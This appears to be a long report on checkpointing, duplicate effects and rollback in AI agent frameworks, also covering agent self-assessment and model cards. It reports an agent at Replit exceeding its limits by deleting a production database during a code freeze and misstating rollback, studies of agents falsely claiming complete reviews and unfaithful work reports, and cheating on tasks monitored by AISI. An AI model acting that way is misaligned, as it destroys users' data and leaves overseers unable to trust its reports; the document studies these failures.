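The problem is easy to fix. A request number, or a flag that marks the message as a fork, lets the framework distinguish the two cases, so the proof no longer applies. Khan therefore adds an interface requirement, called fork intent, that callers have some way to state which case they mean. A company could also avoid the problem by ruling out one of the cases, for example by never allowing a second branch with the same answer.

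This result doesn't justify a framework ignoring a changed answer, because a "reject" that follows an "approve" is clearly not a duplicate.

### Counting effects outside the framework

The main tests contain no language model. Khan replaced the agent's steps with a few lines of Python that always produce the same values, so a repeated effect cannot be due to a model choosing differently. This is reasonable because the properties being tested concern how the framework saves and restores a run, and that code is the same whichever model calls the tools.

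The crashes happened at fixed points, so no verdict depends on chance timing, except in the tests of simultaneous messages. In the simplest tests, a step raised an error at a chosen line. In others, Khan killed the process after the step's result had reached the disk, using SIGKILL, an operating system signal that a program cannot intercept. One test covered every stopping place in a two-step program that writes to storage five times. Khan killed one run after the first write, another after the second, and so on.

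Khan also fixed the exact version of every package. In an early trial with a loosely specified installation, CrewAI appeared to write no checkpoint files. With the versions fixed, CrewAI did write them under the same settings, and Khan withdrew the observation.

The effect ledger started as a simple counter in the test program. For the tests with durable storage, Khan used a separate SQLite database, and each step's "effect" was adding a row to it. Each row reached the disk before the step finished, so the ledger could in principle miss an effect but could not record one that had not happened. In one test, a separate process kept the ledger and survived the crash.

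To see whether the tests needed the ledger, Khan changed them to read the framework's own state instead. They then no longer detected a fault in which two processes each used the same approval, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' account of self-attested checks predicts. Khan also planted eight small faults in LangGraph's resume code, and the tests caught all eight. This second check is weaker because Khan put the faults in places the tests already covered.

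### A duplicate that CrewAI's state doesn't show

In the version 1.14.2 edition of *Checkpointing*, CrewAI promises that crews, flows and agents can resume "without re-running completed work". A crew is a group of agents that share tasks, and a flow is a program made of linked steps. Khan quoted the sentence from CrewAI's website as of 16 July 2026 and tested version 1.15.2, then the current release.

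The test used a two-step flow. The first step adds 1 to a counter and the second adds 10, so a correct run ends at 11. The first step finished, CrewAI saved a checkpoint, and the second step crashed. When Khan restored the checkpoint, CrewAI ran the first step again. The counter still ended at 11 because CrewAI recomputed it from its starting value instead of continuing from the saved 1.

CrewAI has another way to save a flow, called "persist". It does restore the saved 1, but then repeats the first step on top of it:

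| Run | Final counter | Effects of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 11 | 1 |
| Restored from a checkpoint | 11 | 2 |
| Restored with "persist" | 12 | 2 |

"Persist" gives a developer some chance of noticing the fault because its total is wrong, although that also makes it look worse here. Someone who checked only the final counter would pass the checkpoint feature. If the first step had been a payment to a supplier, the flow's records would show one payment and the bank's would show two.

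Killing the process instead of raising an error gave the same duplicates in every repetition. Khan has not tested crews, which need live agents, although CrewAI's most specific promise about skipping finished tasks is about crews.

### LangGraph after a pause and after a crash

LangGraph runs nodes in rounds called supersteps and saves a full checkpoint at the end of each round. Within a round, it also saves the result of each node that finishes so that, on resuming, "we don't re-run the successful nodes" (LangChain, *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2*).

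LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat the step before a pause for approval when the run resumed, but it did repeat a finished step after a crash. Khan killed the process after the step's result had been saved to disk, then resumed the run in a new process. LangGraph ran the step again, and the number of effects in the ledger rose from one to two. The result was the same whether checkpoints were stored in memory, SQLite or PostgreSQL. In the test with five stopping places, LangGraph recovered every time, but it repeated completed work at all four places where the run was still unfinished.

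A sales demo that only pauses for approval therefore shows the case that works.

Khan counts the crash result as a broken promise, which is open to dispute. LangChain's sentence is about a node that fails while others in the same round succeed. When Khan tested that situation without killing the process, LangGraph kept the successful node's result. But the sentence also includes the words "whenever we resume", which most developers would take to include a restart after a crash.

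In a second failure, LangGraph ignored a changed answer. Khan answered an approval with "true", then sent "false" to the same checkpoint, using the address that LangGraph's documentation gives for starting a new branch. Both times the program behaved as if the answer had been "true". LangGraph had saved the second answer but never read it. The rule that caused this exists for a sensible reason, to make sending the same answer twice harmless.

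The problem is worse with a live model. Khan had a Claude model call a tool after an approval, then sent an edited decision for the same approval. The agent repeated its first answer word for word, and the tool ran again with the old value. If a manager corrected an approved payment from $500 to $50, the supplier could receive a second $500.

LangGraph may have another method that works. *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume*, a LangChain forum thread about the JavaScript version, recommends either attaching the answer to the interrupt's identifier or forking the run by updating its saved state. Khan tried the first in Python and got the same failure, but does not report testing the second.

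In the third failure, a step put an empty value into a list that should hold only text, and LangGraph saved it without an error. If that was the last step, no error ever appeared. If it was an earlier step, an error appeared one step later, and from then on LangGraph could not read the run's history.

### One approval, sixteen effects

LangGraph ignores a second copy of an approval that arrives after the run has finished. Khan also sent the same approval from two processes at once, as might happen if a manager double-clicked and two web servers each handled a click. The approved action ran twice in each of the ten repetitions, with SQLite and with PostgreSQL. No error appeared, and LangGraph's saved state showed a single branch.

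The cause is familiar from database programming. Each process reads that the approval is unused and goes ahead, and LangGraph records the use too late to stop the others. With sixteen processes, one approval produced sixteen effects in every repetition. Across two computers and 720 runs, Khan counted 3,970 effects where there should have been 720.

The risk lasts as long as the approved step takes to run. Khan made that step artificially slow and spread four copies of the approval over longer and longer periods. The table, calculated from Khan's figures for SQLite, gives the average number of effects per approval, which should always be one.

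| Duration of the approved step | All at once | Spread over 0.1 s | Over 0.5 s | Over 1 s | Over 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

A payment step that waits several seconds for the bank is exposed to duplication throughout the wait. Duplicates also occurred in all ten runs with the two processes on different machines, when the second approval arrived while a five-second step was still running. In an earlier attempt with a two-second step, the slower machine's message arrived too late and had no effect.

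These tests show that duplicates will happen if copies of an approval arrive close together. They don't measure how often real systems deliver an approval twice within a few seconds, which depends on how the developer built the software around the agent.

### Promising less, or failing to resume

LlamaIndex Workflows did well, partly because its makers promise less. LlamaIndex's *Writing durable workflows* explains that finished steps do not run again, but a step in progress when the snapshot was taken restarts from the beginning, which it calls "at-least-once". Khan tested two ways of waiting for a person's answer in version 2.22.2. If the developer puts the work before and after the answer in separate steps, nothing repeats, and a changed answer takes effect. If a single step waits for the answer partway through, everything in that step before the wait runs again, as documented.

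LlamaIndex's example processes a hundred items, eight at a time, so resuming after a crash can repeat up to eight of them. The documentation calls this "wasted compute, not wrong output", which is fair for the example. If the items were supplier payments, a company could pay up to eight suppliers twice.

Pydantic-graph 1.107.1 avoided duplicates after a crash in the middle of a step, but only because it could not resume. The first step had finished and pydantic-graph had saved its state, but it failed to restore the file it had written. An invoice agent built on it would not pay an invoice twice, but might not pay it at all until someone intervened. A crash between steps caused no problems. Crashes in the middle of a step are probably more common, since agents spend most of their time inside steps, waiting for models and tools. Version 2 removes the feature for saving state.

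Khan tested AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 more narrowly. AutoGen has no built-in approval step like the one used in the other tests, and it returns the saved state to the developer, who has to store it. Restoring the same state twice caused no extra effects, and AutoGen raised an error when Khan tampered with the state. Schneider's *Still Not Durable* describes Microsoft Agent Framework, which Khan did not test, as AutoGen's successor. According to Microsoft, the successor saves a checkpoint only when every part of a superstep has finished. Resuming after a crash partway through might therefore repeat the finished parts, as in LangGraph, but a test is needed to confirm this.

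### Broken promises, weaker promises and silence

No framework has adopted the six properties Khan proposes, so Khan classifies a violation as a broken promise only when the behaviour contradicts the framework's own documentation or the framework saves corrupt data without warning. If the documentation states a weaker rule and the framework follows it, Khan records a documented divergence. If the documentation doesn't address the matter, Khan reports the repeated work and gives no verdict.

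| Framework | Continues from saved state | Effects happen once | Follows a changed answer | Saves only valid data | Uses an approval once | Recovers consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Pass after a pause | Pass after a pause; broken promise after a crash | Broken promise | Broken promise | Pass in sequence; fails with simultaneous copies | Pass |
| LlamaIndex Workflows, separate steps | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
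| LlamaIndex Workflows, waiting inside a step | Weaker promise, kept | Weaker promise, kept | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, checkpoints | Broken promise | Broken promise | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, "persist" | No promise; repeats work | No promise; repeats work | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Pass, but cannot resume after a mid-step crash | Pass, for the same reason | Not tested | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
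| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Not tested | Pass on restore | Not tested | Pass on restore | Pass on restore | Not tested |

The labels are fair to the frameworks' makers, but they favor makers who promise less. CrewAI's two features both repeat the first step, but only the one with a clear promise counts as broken, so a maker could improve its label by deleting the promise. A buyer who follows Grossman would assume from the lack of a clear promise that "persist" repeats work, even without seeing Khan's result.

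The table also can't be used to rank the frameworks. LangGraph has the most failures partly because Khan tested it hardest, while CrewAI was tested on only two properties. Khan concludes that no two of the five frameworks behave alike, but the evidence is weak for AutoGen and LlamaIndex, which had the same results on every property tested in both and differ only in the features they have.

### Runs with live models

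An obvious objection is that a few lines of Python are not an agent. Khan therefore ran 240 tests with real models, again looking only at how often the tools had acted:

| Test | Framework | Models | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a paused tool call | LangGraph | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 80 |
| Restore a saved session | OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 80 |
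| Change the answer | LangGraph | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 of 80 |

A fault that appears in all 80 runs fits Khan's explanation that LangGraph reads the old answer whichever model is running, so a newer model should not remove it. The passes are less informative, because each model completed only 40 runs of each test, and 40 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 9%.

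These live runs also leave out the most worrying cases, a CrewAI restore and a LangGraph process killed mid-run. Neither was tested with a model attached, so the evidence for both comes from the simplified programs.

### Repairing the framework, and where the bank has to help

Khan also wrote REMIT, a repair for LangGraph that sits between the framework and its storage. It makes a changed answer take effect and rejects invalid data before LangGraph saves it. An optional setting stops two processes from using the same approval. Khan does not report a fix for the work that LangGraph repeats after a crash.

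REMIT first tried to stop simultaneous approvals by checking for a duplicate when LangGraph saved its record of the approval. This failed because the second process got an error only after its effect had happened. Khan then moved the check to the moment when LangGraph reads the checkpoint, before the step runs, and the effect happened only once in each of the ten runs on each database. A developer who adds a safeguard at the wrong point could therefore see an error in the log that suggests the duplicate was blocked, even though the payment was made twice.

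The setting is off by default because LangGraph uses the same function to resume a run and to inspect one. With the setting on, a monitoring tool that inspected the paused invoice run could use up the manager's approval, unless the tool's developer had marked the request as an inspection.

Khan got better behaviour without a patch by running a similar task on DBOS, a library that records each step in a database and reuses the recorded results after a crash. DBOS passed every test Khan tried, including a killed process and a changed answer. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval, but that hardly matters for an agent that waits two days for a manager.

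Even DBOS leaves one gap. If the process dies after the bank accepts a payment but before the software records it, the software's records don't show whether the payment went through. When Khan killed a process in this gap during a check of the ledger, the resumed run produced a duplicate every time. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a reference such as the invoice number that stays the same across retries, so that the bank can reject a repeat. AWS states that recovery is safe only if steps are idempotent.

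### How far to trust the results

Khan wrote the properties, the tests and the repair, and so has some interest in finding faults for the repair to fix. REMIT is free, which limits any financial interest. The paper also reports many passes and discloses several of Khan's mistakes, including earlier "proofs" about REMIT that were true by definition, which Khan deleted.

Other users had already reported some of the findings: LangGraph's ignored answers and invalid checkpoints, and CrewAI's repeated steps. LangGraph's repeat after a crash and pydantic-graph's failure to resume were new, so Khan is the only source for them.

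Khan repeated nearly all the tests on a second machine, but the same team ran the tests on both. At one point, a results file for the second machine turned out to be a renamed copy of one from the first. Because the results were supposed to match, comparing them could not reveal the copy. Khan disclosed this and added a check that flags files from different machines with the same timestamp. Outsiders could not easily look for similar problems because the test code was private when Khan posted the paper.

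The study covers only the routes through each framework that Khan chose, and doesn't estimate how many deployed agents are affected. A developer who already uses idempotency keys may never notice any of these faults. The tests use a ledger in place of a real payment service, so they don't cover what a bank does with a repeated request. They also don't examine the harm that can remain after a framework resumes correctly.

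### Since August

As of early December 2026, the frameworks' makers do not seem to have replied to the study, and nobody seems to have repeated it independently. Diagrid's *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* reaches a similar conclusion about LangGraph and CrewAI, describing their checkpoints as save points that leave developers to prevent duplicate work. Diagrid sells a competing product and argues from the frameworks' design, so its argument adds little to Khan's measurements.

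CrewAI's documentation for version 1.14.4 still included the promise about completed work, but a later edition of its *Checkpointing* page replaces it with "Completed tasks are skipped". Tasks belong to crews, so CrewAI could argue that the new wording doesn't cover the steps of a flow, in which case Khan's test would not contradict it. But the page still offers checkpointing for a "crew, flow, or agent", and few readers would notice the distinction. The later edition also omits the warning that checkpointing was in early release.

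CrewAI's current page has a new section on what a restore does not bring back. It lists guardrails written as code, which check a task's output, but not repeated flow steps. CrewAI does not save these guardrails, and they do not run after a restore. If the invoice agent relied on one to catch wrong amounts, it would resume without that check. CrewAI warns the developer that the guardrails will be missing when it writes the checkpoint.

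There is no sign of a fix for the repeated steps. CrewAI's release notes for versions 1.15.3 to 1.15.20 do not mention one. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists usage tracking for checkpoints and a change to their text encoding in version 1.15.21. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) covers most versions from 1.15.29 to 1.15.45, the last dated 24 November. The closest entry is a fix in 1.15.41 that keeps the output of earlier steps when a flow resumes after human feedback, which is different from resuming after a crash. Release notes can omit changes, so a developer who uses CrewAI would need to repeat the two-step test on the current version to see whether steps still repeat.

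## Rollback in use, and what agents say about it

Khan counted effects in small programs that nobody depended on. In ordinary use, people find out whether rollback works after something has gone wrong, and their first information about what they can recover may come from the agent that did the damage.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it not to change code without permission. During this code freeze, the agent deleted the production database, which held live records for over 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, Gizmodo reported.

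LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's posts of 18 July. In one, he wrote that the agent had assured him that Replit's rollback did not support databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of this one. He ended the post by reporting that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work".

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, and according to NDTV he added that Replit keeps backups and can restore them with one click. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Gizmodo credits Lemkin, and Fortune (2025) says he did it manually, but *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which reposts an article based on an interview with Masad, credits Replit. Both versions could be true if, as the engineer Vanlightly describes, Lemkin used Replit's own rollback feature against the agent's advice.

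The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide contradicted the agent by listing "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. But the guide's next sentence limits rollback to the "development environment", and Lemkin had lost a production database. Masad announced that development and production databases would be separated automatically only after the incident. Anyone who had consulted the documentation instead of the agent might still have been unsure whether a rollback would restore the database.

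Under Replit's current rules, the agent would be right that a rollback does not change the production database, but it would still be wrong that the data was gone.

Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. The agent also said it had "panicked" when it found what looked like an empty database. Because the same agent had made the false statement about rollback, its explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened.

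This case shows that an agent can be wrong about rollback on its own vendor's platform, and that the mistake can go against the vendor's interest. Mittal's model predicts a different kind of false statement. One case can't show how often agents make such mistakes, and the news rarely covers rollbacks that work as expected or agents that correctly report that a rollback is impossible.

Incident collections can also mislead. In the AI Incident Database's entry *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the incident title still ends with "Leading to Loss of Production Data", so someone counting titles would wrongly record this as a failed recovery.

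Reversing an agent's work seems to be common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures. Kore.ai, which sells agent software, commissioned the survey. Neither figure shows how many of the reversals worked.

### A correct restore into a changed world

Lemkin's rollback worked as designed and gave him what he wanted. Wu and colleagues study restores that also work as designed but leave the agent relying on permissions, approvals or checks that are no longer valid.

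They examined 12 checkpoint systems. Some save the framework's record of the run, some save project files, and some save a whole virtual machine. None of them saves the outside world. Suppose the invoice agent saves a checkpoint at time $t_c$ and someone restores it at a later time $t_r$. The agent then continues from its old state $s_{t_c}$ in the current world $W_{t_r}$. Write $\Gamma(s, W) = 1$ if the approvals and assumptions in state $s$ are valid in world $W$, and $0$ if they are not. The dangerous case is

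$$\Gamma(s_{t_c}, W_{t_c}) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad \Gamma(s_{t_c}, W_{t_r}) = 0$$

If the manager approved the payment before the checkpoint and withdrew the approval afterwards, even a perfect restore will wrongly show the payment as approved.

This is one of five types of failure that Wu and colleagues define. To see how common these failures are, they ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and repeated the later steps where necessary. The invoice examples below are illustrations.

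| What goes wrong | Invoice example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent's notes record that it checked the invoice file, but the file has since changed | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The files return to a point before a correction, the conversation to a point after it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The manager has withdrawn the approval | 11.4% |
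| The repeated steps turn out differently | The agent spot-checks other invoices and misses an error it found the first time | 67.7% |
| An external effect has left no record | The agent has paid, but its restored state shows the payment as pending | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues count any state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, so the high figures do not mean that two thirds of runs had a serious security hole. The 2.3% is probably far too low for an invoice agent, because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services, whereas an invoice agent makes a payment in almost every run.

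Saving more helps with only some of these failures. E2B, which saves a sandbox's files and memory together, had no failures of the first two types in 347 runs. It still had 55 in which the outside world had changed and 175 in which the repeated steps turned out differently.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether ordering the steps correctly could prevent the last type of failure. They built 96 small workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when the checkpoint came first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. The rates are this high because the researchers always interrupted the workflow at the worst moment, so they don't predict how often real agents fail. The results do show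 that reordering the steps can't replace an idempotency key.

To handle changes in the outside world, Wu and colleagues recommend saving concrete values. They found 1,357 expressions in the runs, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning can change between the checkpoint and the restore. For example, an invoice agent should save the account number the manager approved, because "the supplier's current account" may refer to a different one by the time the agent resumes.

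### When others have acted on the result

A rollback can also be technically possible but unacceptable because later work depends on what it would undo. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. One part of the assistant reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and another picks a time and sends the invitations. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The software can restore and rerun the first part, but the invitations have already gone out, and they may name a time that the new run would not propose.

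DART is a program that decides whether to allow such a partial rollback. It requires all of the following:

- The software can identify exactly which part of the run failed.
- A suitable checkpoint exists for that part.
- Restoring it would not reopen unrelated work.
- No completed later step has used the output that the rollback would discard.
- The developer's rules allow a rollback past any external effects since the checkpoint.

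If any condition fails, DART reruns the whole task instead. A complete rerun can be unsafe, although Yang, Li and colleagues call it "always safe but wasteful". In their own example, it would send a second set of invitations.

DART was tested against restoring the failed part to its starting point, in navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks where later work could no longer be discarded. The restore failed in all three areas, while DART completed every task and typically repeated one or two steps, compared with roughly 17 to 29 for a full rerun. On a runtime based on LangGraph, ordinary checkpoint restore failed in the scheduling comparison but succeeded in the navigation one. An audit of 47 recovery decisions found no unsafe rollback among the 35 that DART allowed and no mistaken refusal among the other 12. With only 35 cases, the true rate of unsafe approvals could still be as high as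 about 8%.

DART relies on declarations too. Developers specify by hand what each step uses and which effects a rollback may cross, so if a developer wrongly marks payments as reversible, DART will let a rollback cross them. It reacts only to visible failures such as errors and timeouts, so it would not react to a duplicate invoice that a manager discovers a week later. It also assumes that the framework's restore works correctly, which Khan found is not always true.

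### Agents' predictions of their own success

Lemkin's agent made a false statement about what was possible. Researchers have studied related statements, in which a model estimates its chance of completing a task.

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident on average, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve.

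In the second, models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that a model could fulfil about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began declining about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Both models' choices made sense given their estimates of their chances of success, so the problem was that the estimates were wrong.

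In the third experiment, the models worked on longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only one of the ten models tested, GPT-4o, became substantially less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software tasks. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the first agent started or after seeing its solution. The last two columns of the table show how well these estimates separate successes from failures, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than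 guessing.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Separation before the work | Separation after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

A buyer who knew that a model's estimates ran 38 points too high could correct the overconfidence by subtracting 38. Poor separation is worse, because no adjustment helps when successes and failures receive almost the same estimates. Seeing the finished work did not improve the separation and may have reduced it, but with 100 tasks the differences are too small to be sure.

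Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, lowered the share of failed tasks that it confidently rated as successes from 72% to 45%. It also more than doubled the cost of each review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instruction lowered all estimates by about the same amount, so the model got no better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

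Asking several models is not a reliable substitute for a test either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The makers of these models have since released much stronger ones, which may estimate better. Neither study asked about rollback.

### Reports of finished work

An agent should find it easier to report what it has already done, because the record of its actions is in front of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service. They asked each agent to review a set of files and explain how it had scoped the review, then compared its final report with its recorded tool calls. The test was lenient, since an agent counted as having opened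 a file if it had seen a single distinctive line of it.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The table shows how the reports dealt with this for four of the twelve models and for all runs combined.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
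| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Even if every agent that opened all the files reported doing so, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would be true. The chance that an agent had opened all the files was 32% before taking its report into account, so a claim of completeness raises that chance by at most 15 percentage points.

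The false claims also hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened everything. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (77%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Agents do seem to behave better on shorter tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test with small code repositories, each offering a shortcut that would make the job look finished. Most of the 14 agents and models never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Each had only 12 chances, though, so a perfect score is still compatible with doing so about 22% of the time.

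In a less reassuring part of the same test, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along with the false claim every time without pointing out the contradiction, while Claude Code never did. A manager who asks "you can undo this payment, can't you?" may therefore get a "yes" that depends more on how the question was worded than on whether the bank can reverse the payment.

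Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports, counting both false claims and claims that went beyond what the agent's records supported. The paper's figures imply that about a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful.

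Most of these problems are subtler than inventing work. Yang, He and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved. For example, two agents had a real success to point to, but it was not evidence for their claims. One passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The other reported production as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy status belonged to an older version.

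Admissions of failure seem more reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents, compares the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, however, and Lemkin's agent showed that bad news can also be false, at least when it concerns what a platform can do.

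### Cheating is a different measure

Buyers may come across another figure that looks like a measure of honesty. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, so two models from the same company can differ widely.

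Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. An agent can cheat and admit it, or follow every rule and then claim to have read a file it never opened. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion counts as cheating, and the missing report is a separate failure. A cheating score of 0.8% therefore doesn't measure how many of an agent's reports are true.

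The UK's AI Security Institute also looked separately at what agents did and what they said about it. To detect cheating in its tests of hacking skills, it had a language model read each agent's full record of reasoning and actions and flag anything outside the rules. Because this monitor can miss cases, the institute treats the cheating rates as minimums. All five models cheated at least once. When the institute asked them about the cheating afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

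### Using an agent's statement as a prompt for a check

Suppose the invoice agent reports that it paid the invoice once, marked it as paid and emailed the supplier. The report is useful because it tells the company which records outside the agent to check: the bank's list of transfers, the accounts database and the supplier's inbox. If the agent reports that a step failed, the company should probably pause the run before investigating. If it reports that a rollback is impossible, someone should ask the vendor or try a restore on a copy before giving up on the data.

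The company should not rely on the agent's report to decide whether to accept the work. If a program released the next payment whenever the report contained "all checks passed", that check would be self-attested. Comparing the report with the agent's tool records is much better. A detector that Yang, He and colleagues built to do this caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. To confirm a payment, the company still needs the bank's list.

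A report also cannot prompt a check on something it omits. In the review tests, 19% of all runs ended with a gap that the agent neither mentioned nor explicitly denied. The company therefore needs a short list of checks that it makes regardless of the report, starting with the number of transfers per invoice.

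## Model cards and system cards compared with conformance tests

An agent's report on its own work covers a single run, so a buyer who wants to judge the whole product can turn to documents that the developer publishes. A model card describes an AI model. A system card is meant to describe a model together with the software and safeguards around it, although Anthropic also uses the name for the document that accompanies a new model. The A2A protocol's agent cards are a different kind of document. Model and system cards report intended uses, test results and limits, so they give a buyer much more information than a line such as "supports rollback". But unlike with a conformance test, the developer decides what to include.

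### From a two-page record to a long report

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual performance scores. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine sections of the published 2019 version: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, numerical results, ethical questions, and caveats and recommendations. The card was meant to fit on a page or two, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). The two original examples covered a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

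The most useful idea in the proposal was to break results down by group. Suppose a smile detector classifies 95% of the faces in a test set correctly. It could be correct for 98% of the faces in a group that makes up five sixths of the set, and for only 80% of the rest. The detector would meet a pass mark of 90% despite this difference, which a breakdown would show. Mitchell and colleagues also asked developers to explain why they had chosen their metrics and groups.

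*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM Research, proposed that providers of AI services complete a document for consumers to examine, modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity. According to the paper, many industries use these declarations to describe a product's origins and the tests it has undergone, often without being legally required to. The AI version would cover a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance.

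The resemblance is partial, because a supplier's declaration has to name the requirements the product meets. A provider could truthfully fill in headings such as "performance" and "safety" for a service that meets no external requirement.

Developers adopted documentation without settling on one format. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen, including model cards and FactSheets. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This gives developers some reason to write a card, though not necessarily an accurate one.

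The largest AI companies now publish far longer documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accompanies the company's system cards and assesses the risks from several models together. Its section on misaligned models is more than 65 pages long.

### Five points of comparison

Two documents show how far current practice is from a conformance test. The first is a section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, written by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about the model's ability to do AI research. Based on observations from 23 September, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. The second is the public documentation for HubSpot Breeze, a platform where businesses build agents that work with their internal databases, as Staufer and colleagues found it at the end of 2025.

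| | Conformance test | METR's part of the Mythos 5.2 card | HubSpot Breeze documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the property? | Authors of the standard | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | HubSpot |
| Is a pass mark fixed beforehand? | Yes | No; METR compares the model with an earlier one | None published for the agents' behaviour |
| Who runs the test? | Supplier, customer or outside laboratory | METR, with added information from Anthropic | PacketLabs, a security testing firm |
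| Can others repeat it? | Yes, if the suite is public | Only in part | No, because HubSpot gives no method |
| Which version does it cover? | The product tested | An early snapshot of the model | Not stated |

Under a protocol standard, a supplier can leave out optional features but can't replace a mandatory test with one that its product is more likely to pass. A model developer faces no such restriction. Staufer and colleagues found that the leading AI companies concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, while business platforms treat safety mainly as legal compliance and data security. Both choices are defensible, but neither helps a company find out which agent is less likely to pay an invoice twice.

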